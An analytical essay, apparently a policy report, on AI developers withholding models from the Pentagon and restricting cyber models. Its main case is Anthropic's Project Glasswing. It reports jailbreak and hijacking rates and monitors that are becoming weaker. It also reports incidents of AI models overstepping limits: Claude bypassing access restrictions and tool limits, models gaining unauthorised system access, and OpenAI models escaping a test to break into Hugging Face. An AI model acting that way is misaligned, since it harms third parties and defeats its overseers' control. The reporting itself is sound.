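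CAISI also tried jailbreaking the models, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Jailbreaking helps a user who already intends harm. Unless it had a malicious insider, a defence ministry would therefore worry more about hijacking, which lets a stranger turn an agent against its user.

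Suppose hijacking is the only danger, and an office gives either agent the same work and access. Without an AI agent, there is nothing to hijack, so N is zero. If the substitute is 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions, S is 12 times F, and the break-even probability is one in 12, or about 8%. Withholding the American model would then increase the expected harm unless at least 11 in 12 such users went without AI. An office that did not trust DeepSeek could keep it away from email and passwords, which would raise the break-even probability.

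There are two reasons not to treat the figure of 12 as fixed. First, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so it would have missed any protections the company adds there. This is still the right test for users who download the model. Second, the evaluation had a political purpose, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the public contest supports the finding that DeepSeek is vulnerable, because participants hijacked its V3.1 model in every scenario on which they could test it. They did the same to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

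CAISI's later evaluations don't show whether newer Chinese models are vulnerable to hijacking. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also found it cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. The published V4 Pro results cover capability and cost but include no hijacking test.

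A buyer can therefore learn from these evaluations that DeepSeek has become more capable and cheaper, but not whether it has become safer. Its greater capability, lower price and readiness to answer military questions could attract a small military or a contractor that can't get an American frontier model. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report.

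### What is public about the GenAI.mil versions

On 31 August 2026, Grok and a military version of ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon built for more than three million personnel and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the grade for sensitive but unclassified data.

That clearance is mainly about where the department stores and processes its data. It gives users reason to believe that what they type will stay on approved servers, but it doesn't show how often the model makes up regulations or whether instructions planted in a PDF can hijack it. ChatGPT also went through months of security testing, but without the results, outsiders can't tell which of these faults the testers looked for.

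The models may have been tested even though no results were published. The public knows about the NSA's review of Grok only because people talked to a reporter. The Pentagon also has good reasons for secrecy, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

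Secret tests can make a model safer if the developer fixes the flaws they reveal. They help much less for an analyst who never sees the results, or an allied military choosing among the same models. The Pentagon could tell its own users about common failures without publishing the attacks that cause them.

Tests also go out of date. CAISI warns that red teams can find new weaknesses even in systems that resist known attacks, so a model that passed in August may fail against an attack invented in November. The stakes will rise as staff give the models more to do. Vincent includes a photograph of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents in July 2026. The platform's restrictions, which one official complained about in September, have a security benefit, since a chatbot can't hide emails in an inbox it can't access.

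The Pentagon can apparently do less independent testing than before. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the department had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office checks whether weapons and other military systems work under realistic conditions, independently of the people buying them. A smaller staff must review fewer systems or review each one less thoroughly. But the cut alone does not show that any language model missed a test, since other offices also test software and this one might never have examined a chatbot used for routine paperwork such as travel forms.

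### The objection to every commercial model

Khlaaf's main argument applies to Claude as much as to its replacements. She told DefenseScoop that, judging from public evaluations, the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual defence standards for systems that support critical military work. She said proper evaluation takes much longer than the Pentagon took to award the four contracts, and that commercial models are a much greater security threat than models built for the military. She also pointed out that Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed the model's instructions. She argued that if a company can shift a model's views that easily, an adversary might do so too.

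If she is right, the difference between Claude and Grok matters less than how far both fall short of an acceptable system. The Pentagon would do better to keep all of these models out of critical work until they pass, so N in the formula would be lower than both F and S. Branch similarly argues that flaws in other models do not excuse Grok.

A fixed standard doesn't address what users do while they wait for a model to meet it. An analyst whose AI fails the test goes back to a spreadsheet that nobody has tested for missed warnings either. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts may not need a full evaluation, and a model that drafts memos hardly needs to meet the standard for a targeting system. Building a model for the military also doesn't guarantee that it works, as the low answer rate of EdgeRunner's original military model showed. Khlaaf's argument is strongest for tasks that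 staff can do without AI and where a mistake could kill someone.

### Claude's own misconduct

Anthropic's reports show that a developer that tests heavily can still produce a model that misbehaves. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude on the internet. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

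Anthropic regarded these actions as much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier. In July, it disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI made a similar disclosure. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations by October.

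For a military user, the habit of working around restrictions could be dangerous. An agent gathering information for a report might reach a database that its user has no permission to read. A good agent would stop and tell the user, because looking for another way in could expose an informant's identity, even when the agent is trying to do what the user asked.

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how hard it looks for them and how much it discloses, so these reports don't show that Claude behaves worse than Grok or ChatGPT. A rival with a shorter list may have a better model, or it may have investigated less thoroughly. To compare the models fairly, testers would have to give each one the same tasks and restrictions. Until someone does that for the military versions, Anthropic can't infer from its own openness that withholding Claude would send users to a less aligned model.

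### Whether weaker models are easier to oversee

Users can partly protect themselves against a misbehaving agent by having a second AI model monitor it. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and blocks anything suspicious. An agent is monitorable to the extent that such checks catch its misbehavior.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its evidence came from testing frontier models before release. In the institute's full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

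A weaker model's errors can do less harm if users catch more of them. Similarly, an older agent that misbehaves more often could be safer to use than a newer one if its actions are easier to trace and the monitor stops a much larger share of the harmful ones.

The institute's findings show a trend among frontier models, but they don't show whether a particular older model would be safer under supervision. The trend also gives the Pentagon little reason to prefer its current suppliers to Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and xAI are building frontier models too. It might be a reason to use an older or smaller model for work where staff can tolerate more mistakes, but users would still need to test whether the monitor detects a hijacked agent. Dziemian and colleagues designed their contest around attacks that leave no sign in the agent's final answer, and they say it is still unknown whether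 a monitor that read the agent's full reasoning would catch them.

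## Cyber defenders and models released only to selected users

In cyber defence, the work a user asks a model to do is often dangerous in itself. A developer needs to know where a flaw is and what input triggers it in order to repair it, and an attacker needs the same two facts to exploit it. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The maintainers repaired it after Anthropic reported it to them, but a criminal with the same model could have kept it secret and used it to crash firewalls.

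Defenders also need offensive skills. They write exploits, or working attacks, to prove that a suspected flaw is real, and they break into their own networks to see how far an intruder would get. A developer therefore can't remove these skills from a model without making it less useful for defense. Releasing the model to everyone would help attackers too, but withholding it entirely would leave defenders without it. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to help only defenders by choosing who gets access. They hope to give those defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

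### Who got access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

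That criterion favours the company that writes a water utility's software over the utility itself. Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The project's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in 1,000 of them.

Allied governments' access was uncertain. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government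 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed only minor, known flaws. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so foreign partners may have kept the older model.

Access was uneven within the US government too. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in the spring, while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude.

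Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access, each of which includes Mythos:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
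| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

Applicants must prove their identity, meet security requirements and, in most cases, let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized level with the US government. It moved the existing Glasswing partners to this level.

The rules are hardest on small firms that do offensive testing. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team access with an industry accreditation, public credit for finding a flaw, or another proof on Anthropic's list. Without any of these, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work for a client. A talented person working alone can get Defense access but not Red Team access. These rules are a reasonable way to keep out criminals with a new company and a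 plausible website, but they can also exclude honest start-ups, whose applications look much the same.

OpenAI began verifying users earlier than Anthropic. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as shifting from restricting what its models could do to checking who was using them. Under the GPT-5.5 version of the programme, everyone could get help reviewing code and fixing flaws. Verified defenders could also analyse malware and check suspected flaws. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks and required stronger verification. By October the two companies' programmes looked alike, but Anthropic had first limited its strongest model to chosen partners for six months.

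How much an excluded defender lost depends partly on how much better Mythos is than other models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it is better at finding flaws. Anthropic's figures show a moderate advantage today. In a test of rediscovering known flaws, reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 missed about 10% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, missed about 19%. But an unverified user gets Opus with its safeguards on, and it may refuse the task.

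### What excluded defenders did

The best-documented case is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems over a weekend, stole login credentials and moved between several groups of servers. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, the security team first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, much as models had refused student defenders' prompts.

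Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on its own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. The substitute was good enough in this case, but it still carried a risk because the attacker had produced much of the text in the log. A model as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's could have followed an instruction hidden there and left part of the attack out of its report.

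The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The attacking models could therefore use skills that the defender's models refused to use even to analyze a log. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to vet a model they could run themselves before they needed it.

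Verified access might have prevented the switch, since Anthropic's Defense level now covers this kind of work. But two days is a long wait during an intrusion, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks. Hugging Face also preferred to keep the data on its own machines, which a hosted model with mandatory data retention doesn't allow.

Few companies could have copied Hugging Face, which already had the servers and staff to run a large model. There is little evidence about what other organisations did. Anthropic said in May that Glasswing had prompted many organisations outside the programme to scan their code with public models, and that customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic sells that service, and it did not say how many of those customers would have used Mythos if they could. Nobody seems to have counted the organisations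 that waited, and companies have little reason to announce that they are waiting.

There is more evidence that Chinese models appeal to defenders than that defenders have adopted them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Uren adds that such models are cheaper and companies can run them on their own hardware. His only example of a company that switched is Hugging Face.

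### How far behind an open model is

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI measured the gap in July and updated their results on 12 August. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The full attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing its data, and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

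Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful US models did so in six and seven. These averages understate the gap because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The gap was widest in a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The US models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

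For attackers, one success in ten may be enough. If each attempt has a 10% chance, an attacker has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and one who tries 100 equally weak networks can expect to break into about ten. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with anything from under 1% to over 40%. It would also be lower against most real companies, because the simulated network had a deliberate route for the attack, no defenders, and no consequences for noisy commands that would normally set off an alarm.

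An unreliable model is a bigger problem for a defender than for an attacker, because the attacker can pick the weakest of 100 networks while the defender has to protect its own. A company that tests its network with Kimi K3 will find some of the weaknesses that attackers with the same model would find, especially if it runs the test many times. It could still miss the route that a US model would take to step 28. So an open model helps a defender more against criminals who have nothing better than against a state with its own frontier model.

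The 11.5-step gap also differs somewhat from the one an excluded defender faces, because the testers switched off the US models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A defender without verified access has to choose between Kimi K3 and a stronger model that may refuse to help, so Kimi K3 could easily be more useful for a test attack. The assessment also didn't measure defensive work such as repairing code or reading logs. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 on the simulated network but was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation.

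Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that permits internal use without a separate agreement. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a small utility could hardly run it on its own equipment. The utility would have to send details of its security weaknesses to whichever company hosted the model.

### Whether access is what limits defence

A defender who finds a flaw still has to get someone to fix it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)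 adds that in about two months Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 more fixes.

That count is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 629 flaws with published fixes, whether or not the maintainers had replied to Anthropic. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded the dashboard's September figure as 421. By this measure, maintainers fixed about 26 flaws a week between the two updates, far more than the 15 that VulnCheck counted in two months. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis by advertising its own product.

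Even so, at 26 a week, repairing the other 4,458 or so flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would take more than three years. This is a rough projection, since many of the reports had only just arrived and some will not need a repair.

Backlogs form at each stage. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blamed a shortage of people to check them. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Poireault reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical in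 severity, whereas the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, so a volunteer who trusts Claude's ratings will have trouble deciding what to repair first.

For these projects, giving more people access to Mythos could make the queue longer without making much software safer. But a software company like Mozilla, which employs engineers to repair its own code, loses a lot if it is left out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The ledger leaves out repairs that partners make to their own products, so VulnCheck's figures can't show whether Glasswing as a whole has failed.

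A water utility is different again because it mostly runs other companies' software. Mythos could find a flaw in a pump controller, but the manufacturer would have to write the fix before the utility could install it. The utility may therefore lose little in fixing software flaws if the manufacturer has access, which supports Anthropic's decision to start with suppliers. But the utility also has to investigate intrusions and check its own settings, which a supplier can't do for it.

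Slow repair is dangerous because, as VulnCheck warned, the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in the ledger in September and about 1,670 in November, though some of those may be flaws that Anthropic's models reported twice. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a serious flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing chance that others using AI will find the same flaw. The new deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but if they can't keep up, attackers will be able to read about flaws that are still unfixed.

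So far, there is little sign that attackers are exploiting these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders' head start worked, since attackers have less use for a flaw that the maintainer has already repaired.

### How long the head start has to be

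Releasing a model only to selected defenders reduces total harm if the fixes they make before others get access prevent more harm than the excluded defenders suffer in the meantime. This differs from the earlier comparison of a single user's options because a general release would also give attackers the model.

As an invented example, suppose each flaw still open when attackers get a comparable model causes one unit of harm. The selected defenders repair 50 flaws a month, but only after spending two months checking their findings. The excluded defenders suffer an extra 40 units of harm a month from ordinary attacks because they lack the model.

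| Head start | Harm the repairs prevent | Extra harm to excluded defenders | Effect of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 | 240 | 40 more units of harm |
| 10 months | 400 | 400 | None |
| 12 months | 500 | 480 | 20 fewer units of harm |

A short head start does badly because excluded defenders suffer losses from the first day, while repairs begin only in the third month. Raising the repair rate to 80 a month cuts the break-even point from ten months to four. Halving the losses of excluded defenders, perhaps by verifying more of them, reduces it to a little over three months. In the example, a general release lets attackers exploit every flaw at once. In practice, defenders would repair some flaws in time, so restriction would be less valuable than it appears in the table.

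Defenders' head start seems to be getting shorter. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

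Some commentators conclude that restriction is already pointless. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are now extremely useful for offensive work. SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that restrictions on American models do little to slow adversaries and leave US defenders worse equipped. That argument rests on GLM-5.2's skill at finding flaws, but the joint test found a much larger gap in carrying out long attacks. An attacker who finds a flaw with an open model may still lack the skill to exploit it, so a defender who finds it at the same time has a chance to repair it first.

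*EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, by Barczentewicz, calls it a dangerous misconception that a few months don't matter, because attack and defence are so unequal. The first months of Glasswing give this argument some support. Its partners had had Mythos Preview for three and a half months when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, and the best open model was still well behind the leading US models. The lead may not have lasted much longer. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back its weights for two weeks.

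If GLM-5.3 does rival the best US models, the selected defenders had a little under five months before anyone could download a model that capable. By early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs to open-source software, and its partners had made an unknown number of repairs to their own software. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks those repairs prevented, or of what the excluded defenders lost in the same months.

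## What refusing to supply can achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their strongest cyber models to give defenders more time. A developer can also refuse for other reasons, some of which still apply even if the user soon finds another model.

### Five possible benefits

A refusal can prevent misuse when no substitute model could do the task as well. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the example of surveillance. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. One record reveals little, but a capable model could combine millions into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". If only Claude could do this well, a refusal would leave the agency with data it couldn't use. To confirm this benefit, testers would have to give rival models the same task, using invented people,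 and see them fail. The leading models are unlikely to fail where Claude succeeds, because they are close in general ability. Such a gap was more plausible for writing exploits in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just moved unusually far ahead of open models.

Even if a substitute exists, refusal may delay the use. Before the ban, sources told Defense One that the Pentagon could need from three months to more than a year to replace Claude on classified networks, because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model and check that the new one worked as expected. A delay lowers risk only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as Congress restricting the purchase of Americans' data or engineers making the model more reliable. To confirm the benefit, an investigator would need to know whether such a protection arrived before the user got the capability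 elsewhere.

A refusal can keep a model out of work it can't do reliably, as Amodei argued about autonomous weapons. To confirm that benefit for a particular weapon, testers would need to compare the error rates of the model and human operators in the same realistic engagements. They would also need evidence that the buyer would leave the decision to people if refused.

After one developer refuses, others may do the same, and buyers may come to accept the limit as normal. The best evidence of such a norm would be a rival adopting a limit it had not planned, with documents or testimony showing that the refusal was the reason. Such a norm would change the substitution probability. Suppose three rivals could replace the refusing developer, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to do so. The chance that at least one agrees is 87.5%. If the first refusal reduces each rival's chance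 of agreeing to 20%, the combined chance falls to about 49%. That is below the 60% break-even probability in the earlier example where having no AI was safest, so the norm would make a harmful refusal useful.

Finally, a supplier willing to refuse can bargain for better testing or a human check on the model's output. Its position is strongest when the buyer has no other supplier, as with Claude on the classified networks in 2025. A concession that the buyer had previously refused would be evidence that the bargaining worked. But a buyer that dislikes depending on one supplier can find others, and the first supplier then loses its bargaining power.

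### Amodei's argument about reliability

Amodei objected to using today's frontier models to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He argued that the models are not reliable enough and that the guardrails such weapons would need don't exist. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable but, according to Amodei, the department had not accepted.

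If Amodei is right about the models, even a buyer who shares none of Anthropic's values has a reason to agree with him. One source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be too catastrophic to accept. The answer depends partly on how often the model is used to make decisions. At that rate per decision, weapons that together made 10,000 firing decisions a day would average one such failure every 100 days.

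The argument is weakest where people are too slow. Axios described a weapon that could destroy a drone swarm almost instantly but might also fire on a civilian flight. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official said that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile, and that Amodei had replied, in effect, that the military could call him and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. If a swarm would sink a ship before the crew could choose which drones to shoot, N is high, and an unreliable model may be safer than none. An operator watching one suspected fighter in a town usually has time to look again.

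The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. This suggests that it would leave weapons decisions to people if Anthropic refused, but it also makes the refusal look less necessary. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because a company that gives up its limits now will struggle to restore them when its models are fast enough.

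### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google had told staff the project was worth only $9 million, while senior executives saw the potential for $250 million a year.

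Microsoft began work on Project Maven in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) reported that Palantir had taken over the work. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that account because public records don't show what Microsoft and Amazon went on to do. He adds that another supplier, Rebellion Defense, reportedly failed in its part of the project.

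Google gave nine months' notice, and Microsoft started in the year Google left, so any gap was probably short. Maven kept growing after Google left. None of these accounts compares the accuracy of Google's software with that of its replacements, so there is no good evidence that Google's exit led to more or fewer deaths.

The refusal had a clearer effect on Google itself. The company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. But in December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the passage about weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI, The Next Web reports. The pledge lasted less than seven years and did not stop Microsoft or Amazon from taking the Maven work.

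### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated without reading its customer's data and found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. In *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, Davies and Abraham (2025) called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war in Gaza.

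By then the unit had probably moved most of the data. Sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites only press reports about where the data was going.

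Israelis disagreed about the effect. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming operations, though an official would probably say that whether or not it was true. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) thought intelligence analysis might become less efficient for a while. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that losing the stored calls could endanger Israelis, because the military used them to detect planned attacks.

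A year later, The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* described court filings saying that Israeli authorities have been unable to open the original recordings of calls by a man accused of joining the attack of 7 October 2023, because Microsoft blocked the service that held them. The FBI has copies of six recordings, and the defendant wants the court to stop their authentication. No ruling had been reported by 16 October 2026.

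The benefit to Palestinians is harder to establish. If Unit 8200 resumed the same surveillance on another cloud, the refusal may have interrupted it only briefly. If the AI tools there were worse, the unit may have analysed fewer calls. Microsoft did add closer checks before national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It may therefore catch the next such project before it starts, when the customer has no archive to move.

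### Whether Anthropic's stand moved its rivals

As Anthropic's deadline approached in February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the letter urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and reported a separate letter from more than 100 Google AI employees to the company's chief scientist. By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed the joint letter, according to Fortune (2026).

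The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff he was seeking the same guardrails as Anthropic for classified work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) appeared on 27 February, and OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", along with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a backlash from employees and customers, Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, OpenAI announced an added ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data.

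Google signed a Pentagon deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Nearly 600 employees had objected in an open letter. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's limits looked weaker than OpenAI's. By then xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports, however, that Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review in February.

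The ban on tracking Americans with purchased data is the best evidence that Anthropic changed a rival's terms. It came four days after Amodei's statement and covered the practice he had described. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department had shared that aim throughout, so the Pentagon may have given up little. OpenAI also says it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, so it might have insisted on limits whatever Anthropic did. The evidence connecting Google's withdrawal from the drone contest with Anthropic's refusal is even weaker.

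The refusal may also have made other companies more compliant. During the negotiations, one official acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers. Those developers then saw Anthropic lose its federal business. Google's employees had less influence than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and Google had closed many of the mailing lists employees once used to organise.

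Despite its bargaining power, Anthropic did not get the two limits. If the Pentagon conceded anything on surveillance, it did so to OpenAI. The letter had asked for a joint refusal, the only response that could have left the Pentagon without a leading substitute, but none of the three rivals joined in.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer could conclude from this that refusing is pointless. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take it if he didn't.

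Glover takes consequences seriously, so he can't dismiss the excuse just because it is convenient, but he thinks people use it too freely. He imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes a bowl, each has obviously robbed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. A developer whose model does one small part of a surveillance programme is in a similar position.

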